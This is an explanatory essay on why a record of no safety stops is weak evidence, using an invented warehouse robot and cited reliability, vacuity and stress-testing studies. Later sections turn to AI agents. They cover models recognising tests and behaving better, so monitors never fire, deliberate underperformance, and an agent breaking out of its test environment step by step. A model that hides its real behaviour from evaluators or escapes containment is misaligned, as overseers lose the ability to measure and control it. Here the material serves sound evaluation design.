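The admirer is now 83% sure that the robot is robust, and the sceptic is 73% sure that its trigger is defective. Both saw the same log and applied the same rule correctly. At the start they disagreed only about how to divide the remaining 20%, and the 100 runs have made that disagreement almost five times as large. More runs of the same kind won't make them agree. Comparing their reasons would be more useful, for example whether anyone has inspected the trigger, or how often a similar controller has needed to stop elsewhere.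 They should also write down their starting beliefs before the tests, since it is easy to choose convenient ones after seeing the result.

The fourth assessor still thinks luck is the most likely single explanation, but the probability of a defective trigger has risen from one in 400 to about one in six. The assumed rate of stops also matters. If the first assessor had expected a stop in only 1% of runs, 100 runs without one would be unremarkable. The probability that the tests were hard and the trigger sound would fall from 80% to 59%, and the probability that the trigger was defective would be 10%.

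### When the test oracle may be wrong

Like a robot that never stops, a system that appears to have stopped correctly on every demand can arouse suspicion, because the test oracle that judged those stops could be wrong. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, study an assessor who isn't sure that the oracle is right.

Littlewood and Wright represent the assessor's beliefs as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others. Its six quantities are whether the specification is correct, whether the oracle is correct, the system's true probability *p* of failure on demand, the test results, the outcome of a formal check of the software against its specification, and the decision to accept the system. A correct oracle detects every failure, and they assume pessimistically that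 an incorrect one detects none. They also let the assessor believe that a wrong specification makes a wrong oracle more likely.

Even moderate doubt about the specification and the oracle makes a large difference. In their earlier work on the reactor, 4,602 tests without a failure gave 99% confidence that *p* was at most one in a thousand, leaving 1% doubt. In one example from the network, the assessor is 80% sure of each. The same tests then leave 7.4% doubt, even though this assessor starts with a much better opinion of the system.

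In another example, an assessor starts out 99.6% confident that the system fails no more than once in a thousand demands, but that confidence drops to 66.8% after the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure. If the specification is correct, the assessor expects about one failure in 2,500 demands, which is well within the claim but should still produce about seven failures in 17,921 tests. With a correct oracle and specification, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing none. A wrong oracle would pass everything, so the probability that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%. The assessor also believes that a wrong oracle usually goes with a wrong specification, and that a system with a wrong specification fails about a third of the time.

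The warehouse testers could create a similar link without noticing. Suppose the same engineer chose the threshold and wrote the rule for judging the video, using the same mistaken braking distance for both. The robot would stop too late, and the rule would count each late stop as correct. If the testers had expected a few bad stops and found none in thousands of demands, they should check the braking distance.

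The title of the 2007 paper refers to safety arguments with more than one "leg", here testing and formal verification. Adding a second successful leg can reduce an assessor's confidence. In one example, 10,006 tests without a failure raise confidence from 80% to 99.96%, but adding a successful verification reduces it to 96.7%. The assessor thinks there is only about a 1% chance that the system is perfect, and an imperfect system almost never passes verification against a correct specification. The model again uses the pessimistic assumption that every system passes against a wrong specification. A pass therefore makes a wrong specification about a hundred times as likely as before.

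These results show what can happen if an assessor holds certain beliefs, and Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold them. They found the surprising examples with numerical search tools and acknowledge that some of the required beliefs look unrealistic, such as near certainty that the specification is correct. Their pessimistic assumptions about wrong oracles and specifications may also exaggerate the effect. In other examples, a second leg reduces doubt. In one, verification and testing each leave 12% doubt alone, but only 4.5% together.

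### When one test result may repeat another

Doubt about whether test results are independent can have the same effect as doubt about the oracle. The IEC 61508 standard assumes independent tests, but a difficult period can cause several failures in a row, and an easy one can produce a long run of successes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens when an assessor can't quite rule out such dependence.

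They add one quantity to the usual model, the probability λ that a test fails if the previous one failed. If λ equals the overall failure probability *p*, the tests are independent. If λ is higher, the results are positively correlated, so successes and failures cluster. If λ is 1, every test repeats the result of the first. A system that fails on 10% of demands would then have a 90% chance of passing every test, however many there are. With independent tests, its chance of passing 100 in a row would be about 0.003%.

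To measure how much such doubts matter, Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method from the study of driving logs in the previous section. A second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), gives an example in which the assessor is 75% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to be confident that it fails on at most one in 10,000. If the tests are independent, the worst case assigns the 75% probability to a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000 and the other 25% to a rate just above one in 10,000. These rates make a good system as unlikely to pass every test as the stated belief allows, and a bad one as likely as possible to pass. Even in this worst case, confidence always rises with further successes.

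If the assessor also allows a 1% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the worst case is that the tests repeat one another and the system is slightly too unreliable. The third column below shows the assessor's confidence in that case. The fourth shows it when the assessor has the same doubt about correlation but is 75% confident that the system has no faults.

| Tests without a failure | Independent for certain | 1% doubt | 1% doubt, possibly fault-free |
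|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| 55,000 | 99.8% | 97.5% | 98.6% |
| 200,000 | over 99.9% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 33.6% | 98.7% |

With 1% doubt, confidence peaks at about 97.5% and then falls. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail about five times in half a million independent tests, and its chance of never failing is less than 1%. If the tests repeat one another, the chance of a perfect record is more than 99.99%, however long the record is. The first of the two papers proves that confidence tends to zero for any smooth spread of beliefs about *p*, as long as the assessor gives positive correlation a nonzero probability.

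The fall may matter little in practice, since it begins only after tens of thousands of tests, and the reactor system in the previous section faced 5,000. The upper limit on confidence matters more. An assessor who needs 99% confidence can't get it from any number of such tests without first reducing the 1% doubt. This kind of doubt can also weaken the claim that the tests support. In another example from the second paper, if 100,000 tests without a failure are independent, they support a failure rate of at most 4.7 in 100,000 with 99% confidence. If the assessor gives a 0.35% chance that the results are positively correlated, that limit rises to one in ten.

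Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, acknowledge that these worst-case beliefs aren't the assessor's own. They call this kind of conservatism "relative, not absolute", since the worst case changes with the claim, the model and the results. But an assessor who wants to reject a particular worst case needs some evidence against it. Salako and Zhao suggest ruling out possibilities such as test cases that happened to be easy, a fault in the procedure that generates them, and an oracle that misses failures.

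Negative correlation, in which failures tend to alternate with successes, makes almost no difference to confidence when there are no failures. Such correlation can arise when testers mix hard demands with easy ones to stress the software. Salako and Zhao note that if the software never fails, the demands the testers thought difficult may not have been difficult for it.

### Systems that may have no faults

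The last column of the table keeps rising because a fault-free system never fails. Any failure rate above zero, however small, makes a perfect record less and less likely as the record grows, but with a rate of exactly zero its probability stays at 1. If the assessor gives that possibility some weight before the tests, successes can't wear it down. In the example, confidence levels off at

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.01 × 0.9999) = 98.7%.

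It doesn't reach 100%, because tests that repeat one another would also produce the perfect record almost every time. More successes therefore can't show which possibility is true.

Littlewood and Wright find the same exception in their network. Testing without a failure can never reduce confidence in the claim that a system is perfect, even with a doubtful oracle, because a perfect system is certain to pass.

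The exception applies only to systems simple enough that they could plausibly have no faults. Salako and Zhao's example is a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% confident has no faults. They don't extend the exception to self-driving cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning. The warehouse robot's trigger might be simple enough to qualify, but its learned controller would not.

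### Why a failure can increase confidence

If the tests only repeat one another, they must all succeed or all fail. A single failure among many successes therefore rules out perfect correlation, the explanation that held confidence down. Salako and Zhao show that, after a few failures, confidence can rise to certainty if enough successes follow, whereas a record with no failures may eventually leave the assessor with almost no confidence. That rise can take a very large number of further successes, and more if the failures came one after another. An assessor who strongly suspected positive correlation from the start may get no benefit, because in the worst case a few isolated failures leave confidence at zero whatever follows.

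A correct safe-stop can provide reassurance similar to that from a failure, without revealing a fault that the manufacturer must repair. If the robot had made one correct safe-stop in its 100 runs, the assessor could have ruled out a dead trigger. Even if mild tests and robust systems each lead to a stop once in 1,000 runs, the probability that the tests were hard and the trigger sound would be about 65% after that stop, compared with 2.3% after none.

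## Were the tests hard enough to require a stop?

In the previous section's first example, after 100 runs without a stop, the assessor considered mild tests the most likely explanation, at about 49%. More runs of the same kind couldn't change that, but a closer look at the existing runs might. If any of them contained a demand, the tests were hard enough to require a stop at least once, and the robot failed to stop. If none did, either the scenes were easy or the controller kept the robot out of trouble in hard ones.

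### Labelling the runs

The definition of a demand, like the test oracle, shouldn't depend on the robot's own danger score, threshold or trigger. For the warehouse robot, testers can define a demand by the speeds and distances that a ceiling camera records.

Suppose the robot slows down at 1 m/s² when its controller brakes normally and at 2.5 m/s² in a safe-stop. Ignoring reaction times, a robot moving at *v* m/s needs *v*²/2 metres to stop normally and *v*²/5 metres with a safe-stop. At 2 m/s, these distances are 2 metres and 0.8 metres. The testers can define a demand as any moment when a person is in the robot's path and closer than its normal stopping distance. A worker 1.5 metres ahead creates a demand if the robot is moving at 2 m/s, but not if it is moving at 1 m/s, because its normal stopping distance is then 0.5 metres.

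If a worker steps out half a metre in front of a robot moving at 2 m/s, even a perfectly triggered safe-stop comes too late to prevent a collision. The robot should still stop, since a slower impact does less harm, but the testers should record such cases separately.

Before the tests, the testers should write down the rule for deciding when the robot needs to stop. The people who apply it to the video shouldn't see the trigger's log, because knowing that the robot didn't stop may lead them to decide that it didn't need to. Some runs will still be unclear. Suppose two people agree that 90 of the 100 runs contained no demand for a stop and that six contained one each, but disagree about the other four. The robot never stopped, so it missed six demands out of six, or ten out of ten if all the unclear runs count. With 95% confidence, it misses at least 61% of demands in the first case and at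 least 74% in the second, so the disagreement hardly matters. If the four unclear runs were the only candidates, however, the disagreement would matter a great deal, because the record would contain either four missed demands or none.

Labelling mistakes distort the results most when demands are rare. If the labellers wrongly mark 1% of quiet runs as demands, 100 quiet runs will produce one false missed demand on average. Someone should therefore recheck every run labelled as a demand, preferably from another camera angle, and a sample of the others.

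The same approach works for an AI agent, although distance isn't a useful measure there. If the agent should stop when it tries to leave its test environment, the testers can define a demand as any command it sends to an outside computer. They can find those commands in the network records without relying on the monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought.

### How close the danger signal came to the threshold

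A run in which a worker stood 2.1 metres away and a run through an empty aisle can both be labelled "no demand". To show how close each run came to requiring a stop, testers can record its margin, which is the threshold minus the highest danger score in the run.

Here are two invented logs for the robot, each with 100 runs and no stops. The threshold is 0.8.

| Highest danger score in the run | Runs in log A | Runs in log B |
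|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | 80 | 100 |
| Above 0.2 | 20 | 100 |
| Above 0.3 | 5 | 100 |
| Above 0.4 | 1 | 100 |
| Above 0.5 | 0 | 80 |
| Above 0.6 | 0 | 40 |
| Above 0.7 | 0 | 20 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In log A, only about a quarter of the runs that reach one level reach the next, 0.1 higher. If that pattern continued, only about one run in 20,000 would reach the threshold, so the lack of stops in 100 runs is unsurprising. The log would look the same with a threshold of 0.6 or 0.95, or with the trigger disconnected. We would expect such a log from mild tests, but also from a robust controller or a sensor that reads too low.

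Log B is stranger. Above 0.5, half as many runs reached each step as reached the one before, so about ten of the 100 runs should have passed 0.8, but none did. If each run had a 10% chance of passing 0.8, the chance that none would is about one in 38,000. Suppose also that 14 runs peaked between 0.75 and 0.8, where the pattern predicts about four. Extrapolating from 100 runs is rough, but something seems to be holding the score just below the threshold.

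The controller may have learned to avoid safe-stops, perhaps because its makers penalised them in training. It might then drive as aggressively as it can without triggering one. Or the sensor may be unable to register anything closer than a certain distance, so the score never rises above 0.79 even when the robot is about to hit someone. The manufacturer could also have set the threshold just above the peaks after seeing them.

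Log B is therefore better evidence than log A that the tests were hard, but it is less reassuring about the robot. A slightly lower threshold would have made no difference in log A, whereas a threshold of 0.75 would have caused 14 stops in log B, so the verdict depends heavily on where the threshold should be.

For either log, the testers can recalculate the danger score from the ceiling camera's measurements. If the camera gives 0.9 where the robot recorded 0.2 or 0.79, the robot's sensor is at fault and the run may well have contained a missed demand. If the two scores agree, the sensor is working, at least over the range that the tests covered.

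The low scores in log A could be due to easy scenes or to a good controller. To find out which, the testers can run the same scenes with a cruder controller, such as one that drives at a fixed speed and brakes only when it detects something directly ahead. They should use dummies or a simulation, since nobody yet knows whether the trigger works. If the crude controller also stays below 0.5, the scenes were mild. If its score reaches 0.9 in 30 of them, the scenes were hard, and the learned controller kept the scores in log A low.

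That second result would rule out mild tests as an explanation in the previous section's first table, leaving a defective trigger and a robust system at about 48% each. If independent labels then show that the learned controller never needed a safe-stop, the robust system better explains the absence of stops, though the trigger may still be defective.

Margins are also easier to interpret in metres or seconds than in points on a score. A difference of 0.05 points might mean a metre at low speed and a few centimetres at high speed, and only someone who knows how the robot computes its score can convert it to a distance.

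### Requirements that hold because nothing happened

Computer scientists encountered the problem of missing demands in model checking, where software examines every state that a model of a system can reach to test whether a requirement always holds. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) uses the example of a requirement that every request be followed by an acknowledgement. A system that never receives a request meets this requirement because it has nothing to acknowledge.

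The requests come from the system's surroundings, so every system passes when the surroundings produce none. These passes are vacuous, like the robot's in runs where nobody comes within braking distance.

To detect such a vacuous pass, we can replace part of the requirement and check whether the log still passes. If the log also satisfies "Whenever a person is within braking distance, the robot speeds up", then the pass did not depend on what the robot does near people. Gurfinkel and Chechik discuss several formal versions of this idea, which differ mainly when a condition appears more than once in a requirement. For a requirement with one condition and one response, we only need to check whether the condition ever occurred.

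Vacuous passes were common in practice. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design. Gurfinkel and Chechik quote the group's finding that these passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. A problem in the environment meant that the engineers had described the circuit's surroundings in a way that made the relevant situation impossible.

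The 20% figure summarizes one laboratory's experience with first runs, before engineers have corrected obvious mistakes. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) also qualify the "always" in *Vacuity in practice*, noting that other studies had found vacuous passes that engineers didn't consider a problem. They propose a narrower definition of vacuity, based on conditions that never arise, and say that in their experience vacuous passes of this kind always indicate a problem.

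We shouldn't expect the same percentage in stress tests, or draw quite the same conclusion from a vacuous pass. A model checker covers everything the model can do, so if no request ever occurs, the model makes requests impossible, which is usually a mistake. In 100 runs of a robot, the condition for stopping may have been possible but never occurred. The pass may then not be due to a mistake, but it still isn't evidence that the robot would stop.

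Engineers have recently started using language models to write these requirements, which makes it easier to produce vacuous ones in large numbers. Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues (2025) say in *LASA* that current language-model methods often produce vacuous checks for computer chips. They compare 11 earlier approaches, none of which tests for vacuity. They are promoting a competing method that does, but a tester can easily check their claim by counting how many of the generated requirements ever had their condition met.

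### Vacuous passes in recorded signals

A robot's log is a series of measurements over time, such as its speed and its distance from a person. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) extend the idea of vacuity to such records. Cyber-physical systems are software-controlled machines, such as cars and medical devices.

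Dokhanchi and colleagues' method looks for each "if" or "whenever" in a requirement and creates a second statement, that the condition never occurred. A recorded run that satisfies this second statement is vacuous, and they see no point in counting it as a useful test. The method works out when each condition can affect the result and looks for it only then. For example, if the requirement is "Whenever a request occurs in the first five seconds, an acknowledgement follows within ten", a request after six seconds doesn't count.

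This was tried on a computer model of a car with an automatic gearbox, in simulated drives of 30 seconds each. A search program chose the inputs, trying to find runs that violated one of four requirements.

| Condition that the requirement depends on | Vacuous runs | Runs in which the condition occurred |
|---|---|---|
| The car shifts from second gear to first | 1,989 of 2,000 | 11 |
| The car shifts into first gear | 1,994 of 2,000 | 6 |
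| Engine speed never exceeds 4,500 rpm | 97 of 307 | 210 |
| The car's speed reaches 80 in the first ten seconds | 1,996 of 2,000 | 4 |

In three of the four cases, more than 99% of the runs could not have revealed a violation of the requirements, even though the program was searching for one. Searching for failures evidently isn't enough if the search rarely creates situations where a failure could occur.

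A tester who counted 2,000 passes for the first requirement might use the rule of three to claim, with 95% confidence, that the gearbox violates it at most 0.15% of the time. If only the 11 relevant runs count, and all of them passed, that upper bound rises to 24%. Even 24% may be too low, because the calculation assumes the runs are independent, and a search program may use earlier runs to choose later ones.

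Dokhanchi and colleagues suggest using the few relevant runs as starting points for more tests. Warehouse testers could start from the run in which the robot came closest to a person and move the dummy a little nearer in each new test.

The fourth requirement in the table also has a formula that doesn't match its wording. As worded, the car must exceed 80 within ten seconds and the engine speed must stay below 4,500 from then on. The formula requires only that, at some moment in those ten seconds, if the car exceeds 80, the engine speed stays below 4,500 from then on. A car that is below 80 at any moment in those ten seconds therefore satisfies the formula. The 1,996 runs in which the car never reached 80 fail the requirement as worded but pass under the formula.

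Dokhanchi and colleagues describe the same problem elsewhere in their paper. They asked people who knew this kind of logic to turn a sentence about a car going above 100 and staying there for 20 seconds into a formula. One of them wrote a formula that is true of every possible car. A similar mistake with the robot would be "At some moment in the run, if a person is within braking distance, the robot stops." A robot that runs over a worker passes if, at any moment in the run, nobody was within braking distance.

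Such mistakes were fairly common in a separate study, in which 20 people from a university and ten from industry used a graphical tool to turn plain descriptions of a car's behaviour into formulas. Of the 87 formulas that Dokhanchi and colleagues checked, five were always true or always false, nine contained a redundant part, and five contained a part that made no difference to the result. The other 68 passed all three checks but may still have expressed the wrong requirement, since the checks find only certain logical faults.

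Checking for vacuity is also limited by its reliance on the recorded signals. If the robot's sensor misses a worker, the check will classify the run as vacuous. With the ceiling camera's measurements, it would count the same run as a missed demand.

### The capital test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Tests on paper can also be too mild. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee American home loans, held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of them in mid-2008. From 2002, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), stress-tested each company every quarter. A statistical model estimated how much capital the company would need to survive ten years of bad house prices and extreme interest rates. The company had to hold that amount plus 30%.

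*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) investigates why the regulator's stress test gave no warning that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would collapse. In all 24 quarters in which the rule applied, both companies reported more capital than the test required, generally by a wide margin. In 2002, three economists had concluded in the series *Fannie Mae Papers* that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". In early 2008, with house prices already falling, the test still indicated that they had far more capital than they needed. On 6 September 2008, the government deemed both companies insolvent and took control of them, and the Treasury eventually paid them $187.5 billion.

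The fall in house prices in the test was too mild. Prices fell by 11% from their peak, whereas actual prices fell by almost 18%. The timing was a worse flaw, because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, and prices in the test rose by 2% over the first ten quarters before they started to fall. OFHEO had copied this path from house prices in one region of the southern United States between 1984 and 1993.

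The model that turned house prices into losses was also out of date. OFHEO had fitted it to loans from 1979 to 1997 and never updated it. In the older data, borrowers who had put down less than 10% were about four times as likely to default as those who had put down more than 40%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Even with the correct house prices and interest rates, the model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default over two years, but the actual figure was 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

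The gentle price path corresponds to a mild test, and the old model to a danger signal that read too low. Frame and colleagues separated their effects by changing one at a time. They applied different versions of the test to 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. The table shows the quarter in which estimated losses first exceeded the legal minimum capital for guaranteeing these mortgages, 0.45% of the loans.

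| Version of the model | With OFHEO's house prices | With the actual house prices |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Updated, with extra information on borrowers and local conditions | Second quarter of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

The original test would have given a warning in the same quarter as the collapse. Correcting either fault alone would have made the warning three quarters earlier, and correcting both, with better data, about two years earlier. The right-hand column benefits from hindsight because it uses the actual price path, which nobody could have known in advance. But OFHEO could have updated the model with data available at the time.

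Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for failing to foresee an 18% fall, which had no precedent in the national price records and surprised most of the market. They also argue that a test can be too severe, because the cost of making the companies hold enough capital to survive any conceivable crash might have outweighed the benefit. So the fall being worse than the scenario helps to explain why the companies failed, but doesn't by itself show that the test was badly designed. Frame and colleagues do think it fair to criticise the assumption that prices would rise first.

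A third assumption, that a company would make no new loans, explains why even the improved versions gave no warning before 2006. More than half of the defaults in 2008 were on loans from 2006 and 2007, which a test in 2005 couldn't include. Taken literally, the results imply that both companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. In 2002, the government's auditors had advised against including future loans because that would have meant guessing how many there would be and how risky. A robot test has the same gap if it includes only the obstacles in the aisle when the run begins.

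The wide margin in the companies' record was therefore weak evidence of safety. The record resembled log A, with the signal well away from the threshold quarter after quarter, but the calculation of the signal was faulty and one of its inputs was wrong. In 2005, OFHEO forced Fannie Mae to correct its accounts. By the corrected figures, the company had fallen short of the separate legal minimum in 2002 and 2003, and its 2003 capital was almost exactly what the stress test required, so at least part of the margin had come from its own bookkeeping.

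### When an AI model recognises the test

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also knew how the test worked. The law required OFHEO to publish it in enough detail for anyone to repeat it, and OFHEO wanted the companies to be able to calculate their requirements in advance. Frame and colleagues think this turned the test into a compliance exercise and would have allowed the companies to take risks that the model didn't capture well.

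Even without such a document, an AI model might recognise a test because the task looks artificial. It may then behave better than it would in real work, as OpenAI acknowledges in the post on measuring alignment mentioned in the first section. A monitor meant to stop the model when it misbehaves would then have no reason to trigger.

If the model recognises a test and behaves well because of it, the test can miss demands that would occur in real use. Let *r* be the share of demands lost this way, and let *d* be the probability of a demand in real use. An otherwise realistic test run then contains a demand with probability *d* × (1 − *r*). If *d* is 5% and *r* is 90%, only 0.5% of test runs would contain a demand, and the chance of seeing none in 100 runs would be about 61%. If the model never recognised a test, that chance would be 0.6%.

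The confidence bound has to change as well. If careful labelling finds no demands in 100 independent runs, the demand rate in tests is at most 2.95% with 95% confidence. With *r* at 90%, the rate in real use could be ten times as high, or 29.5%. If the model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, the runs set no limit on the rate in real use.

An average recognition rate can hide the problem. Suppose ten of the 100 runs are staged emergencies and the other 90 are ordinary tasks. If the model recognises all ten emergencies as tests and none of the ordinary tasks, its recognition rate is only 10%. But only the emergencies were likely to require a stop, so the runs may have included almost no real demands for one. Stress tests are especially prone to this because making a scene more extreme can also make it less believable.

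Testers can look for remarks about testing in the model's chain of thought, or ask it afterwards whether it thought the task was real. Neither method is conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers can also mix tests with tasks from real use and measure how well the model tells them apart when asked, but it may recognise more tests this way than it notices while working.

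It is more useful to know whether recognising a test changes what the model does. The testers could give the model a set of tasks, telling it in a random half of the runs that it is being tested and in the other half that the work is real. If it misbehaves more often when told the work is real, the belief affects its behaviour, and the testers can't simply apply the results of tests it recognised to real use. If it misbehaves equally often in both halves, it may act the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or it may not have believed what the testers told it.

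A model that recognizes a test and believes nothing is real might instead take risks that it would avoid in a company's live systems. The tests would then contain more demands for a stop than real use. Any stops or missed demands would still be evidence of how well the monitor works.

### When testers don't bring out what a model can do

A model may also cause no harm in tests because the test conditions limit what it can do. An AI model's abilities depend partly on its tools, its instructions, and how much time and how many attempts it has. Elicitation means finding the conditions under which the model performs best. If elicitation is weak, the model may fail at a dangerous task that it could complete for a more determined user.

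Small improvements can make a large difference when a task has many steps. Suppose an agent has to complete ten steps to break out of its test environment, and the safe-stop should act when it gets out. If it succeeds at each step half the time and a single failure ends the attempt, it gets out about once in 1,000 runs, and 100 runs would pass without an escape about 91% of the time. If the testers gave it better tools that raised its success rate to 80% per step, it would get out in about 11% of runs, and 100 runs without an escape would be almost impossible. The model is the same in both cases, so the lack of escapes in the first reflects the testers' choice of tools.

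Repeated attempts have a similar effect. An agent with an 11% chance of escaping in one attempt has about a 43% chance of doing so at least once in five, if the attempts are independent. Testers who allow one attempt per task will therefore underestimate the danger when users allow many.

Testers can check whether they have tried hard enough by recording how far the agent got in each run, just as they record the robot's highest danger score. An agent that regularly completes eight of the ten steps is much closer to needing a stop than one that fails at the first. Testers can then give the agent more tools, time or attempts and see whether it gets further. If each addition still helps, they haven't found its limit, and users may later go beyond what the tests covered. If the additions stop helping, that is some evidence of a limit, unless the model has recognised the test and is deliberately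 performing badly.

Better elicitation also makes the tests more dangerous. OpenAI's evaluation in July 2026 was hard enough to require a stop, but the monitors weren't running at the time. Testers who try to create situations that require a stop therefore need a way to end the run that doesn't depend on the safe-stop they are testing.

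## Is the threshold so permissive that the stop comes too late or never?

A robot can go through stress tests with every part working and still never stop when it should, because its designers set the threshold too high. Inspecting the hardware won't reveal this fault, which lies in the choice of threshold, though any other threshold would have had drawbacks too.

### Missed demands and false stops

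Suppose a fleet of warehouse robots has 10,000 close encounters with people in a year. In 100 of them the robot should make a safe-stop, and in the other 9,900 normal braking is enough. The danger score tends to be higher in the 100, but the scores of the two groups overlap. The table gives invented results for several thresholds.

| Threshold | Correct stops | Missed demands | False stops | Correct stops as a share of all stops |
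|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99 | 1 | 1,980 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 97 | 3 | 990 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 92 | 8 | 396 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 55 | 45 | 20 | 73% |
| 0.95 | 30 | 70 | 5 | 86% |
| Higher than any score | 0 | 100 | 0 | undefined |

Raising the threshold reduces false stops but adds missed demands. To reduce both at once, the designers need a danger signal that more clearly separates demands from other situations. Even a good signal produces many false stops when demands are rare. At a threshold of 0.6, the robots stop for 97% of demands, but ten out of eleven stops are unnecessary.

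The threshold also affects how we should interpret a record of no stops. Suppose labelling shows that five of 100 stress runs contained a demand, and those demands resemble the ones in the table. A trigger set at 0.8 would miss all five only about 0.03% of the time, compared with about 17% for a trigger set at 0.95.

Designers have good reasons to want fewer false stops, and the benefit of a higher threshold is easier to see than the harm. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 removes 891 false stops a year and adds 17 missed demands. If one missed demand in 50 leads to harm, there is a 71% chance that none of the 17 hurts anyone in the first year. The warehouse manager will see the robots work better and will probably see no accident. After a year without an accident, the same reasoning supports raising the threshold to 0.9.

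The change also implies a trade-off between injuries and false stops. It is worthwhile only if a missed demand is less bad than about 52 false stops, which means that an injury is less bad than about 2,600 false stops. A manager might not agree to that figure if they saw it written down. But false stops can also be a safety problem, since workers who have released a robot ten times for no reason may stop checking before they release it the eleventh time.

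### What a trigger that never fires is worth

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that keep these costs and benefits apart. They consider a system that relies on machine learning to perceive its surroundings, with a monitor that raises an alarm when the perception seems wrong. Each situation gets a safety score *S* and a mission score *M*, which add up what happens from then on. The measures are averages over all the situations that the system may meet:

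- Safety gain = average of (*S* with the monitor − *S* without it)
- Residual hazard = average of (*S* with perfect perception − *S* with the monitor)
- Availability cost = average of (*M* without the monitor − *M* with it)

The first two always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system, so whatever hazard the monitor doesn't remove is still there.

If a monitor never fires, the system behaves as it would without one. The monitor's safety gain and availability cost are both zero, and the residual hazard equals the original hazard. For the warehouse fleet, we can score each encounter 0 for safety if it contains a missed demand and 1 otherwise, which makes the original hazard 1%. A threshold of 0.8 has a safety gain of 0.8% and a residual hazard of 0.2%, and it needlessly interrupts about 1% of encounters. A trigger that never fires leaves the full 1% hazard, but a manager who measures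 only availability will rate it best.

The same trigger also gets a perfect result in tests that contain no demands. There is no hazard to remove, so the residual hazard is zero, and so is the availability cost. Guerin and colleagues therefore require test data that represent real use. They assume their own data meet this requirement, but admit that in practice the claim would need strong justification.

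Their experiments show that a monitor's results depend heavily on how it is scored. In one, a simulated car drives through a city until a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A monitor stops the car if the camera image looks faulty or the pedestrian detector's results jump implausibly between frames. The researchers ran the scene 53 times, mostly with image faults such as smoke or sun flare. When they scored the detector's errors, the monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard at an availability cost of 6.5%. But when they scored accidents instead, it prevented only half of the collisions and reduced the car's driving time by 80%. Each alarm, even a false one early in the trip, stopped the car for the rest of the run.

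A false alarm can also reduce safety. In another experiment, a drone that has lost track of its position has to choose a landing place, and a monitor rejects places that seem to contain a road or a building. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor sometimes reduced safety by rejecting a good place and leaving the drone with a worse one.

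### The last moment at which a stop helps

In the pedestrian experiment, the simulated car stopped instantly, from one frame to the next. For the warehouse robot at 2 m/s, a demand begins when a worker is 2 metres ahead, and a safe-stop is useful only if it comes by 0.8 metres. That leaves 0.6 seconds, and a 0.1-second delay between the measurement and the brakes uses up a sixth of it.

If the danger score reaches the threshold only when the worker is 0.7 metres away, the robot starts a safe-stop but still hits the worker at about 0.7 m/s. The log contains a stop, but the run counts as a missed demand. With a slightly higher threshold, the trigger would fire only after the impact, and if the testers end each run on contact, the log would contain no stop.

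In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) measured how often alarms come too late. They simulated a one-tenth-scale car driving through six crossing cars. Its controller plans a path 20 times a second by solving an optimisation problem that requires it to keep a set distance from every obstacle. The solution also gives a number for each obstacle that indicates how much easier the task would be if the car could pass a little closer. They added these numbers up into a danger signal called dual stress and compared it with 15 detectors based on distances and speeds, such as the time left before a collision.

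The researchers tuned all the thresholds on 500 scenarios, limiting each of the two methods to false alarms in at most 10% of the harmless ones. They then ran 2,000 new scenarios, of which 316 ended in a collision. In 309 of these, braking after the first moment could still have prevented the collision. An alarm counted only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the deadline, the last moment at which full braking would still work.

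| Collisions that braking could have prevented | Number |
|---|---|
| Only dual stress gave an alarm in time | 85 |
| Only the 15 other detectors gave one in time | 18 |
| Both did | 128 |
| Neither did | 78 |

The remaining 78 collisions also triggered an alarm, but the best one came a median of 0.05 seconds after the deadline. An evaluation that ignored timing would therefore credit the two methods together with detecting all 309 collisions, when they detected 75% by the deadline. A permissive threshold is one possible cause of such small delays, but not the only one. In a separate test at an intersection, dual stress gave no useful warning of cars crossing faster than about 2 m/s, because the signal needs roughly a second to build up. Chahine and colleagues attribute this to the signal rather than the threshold.

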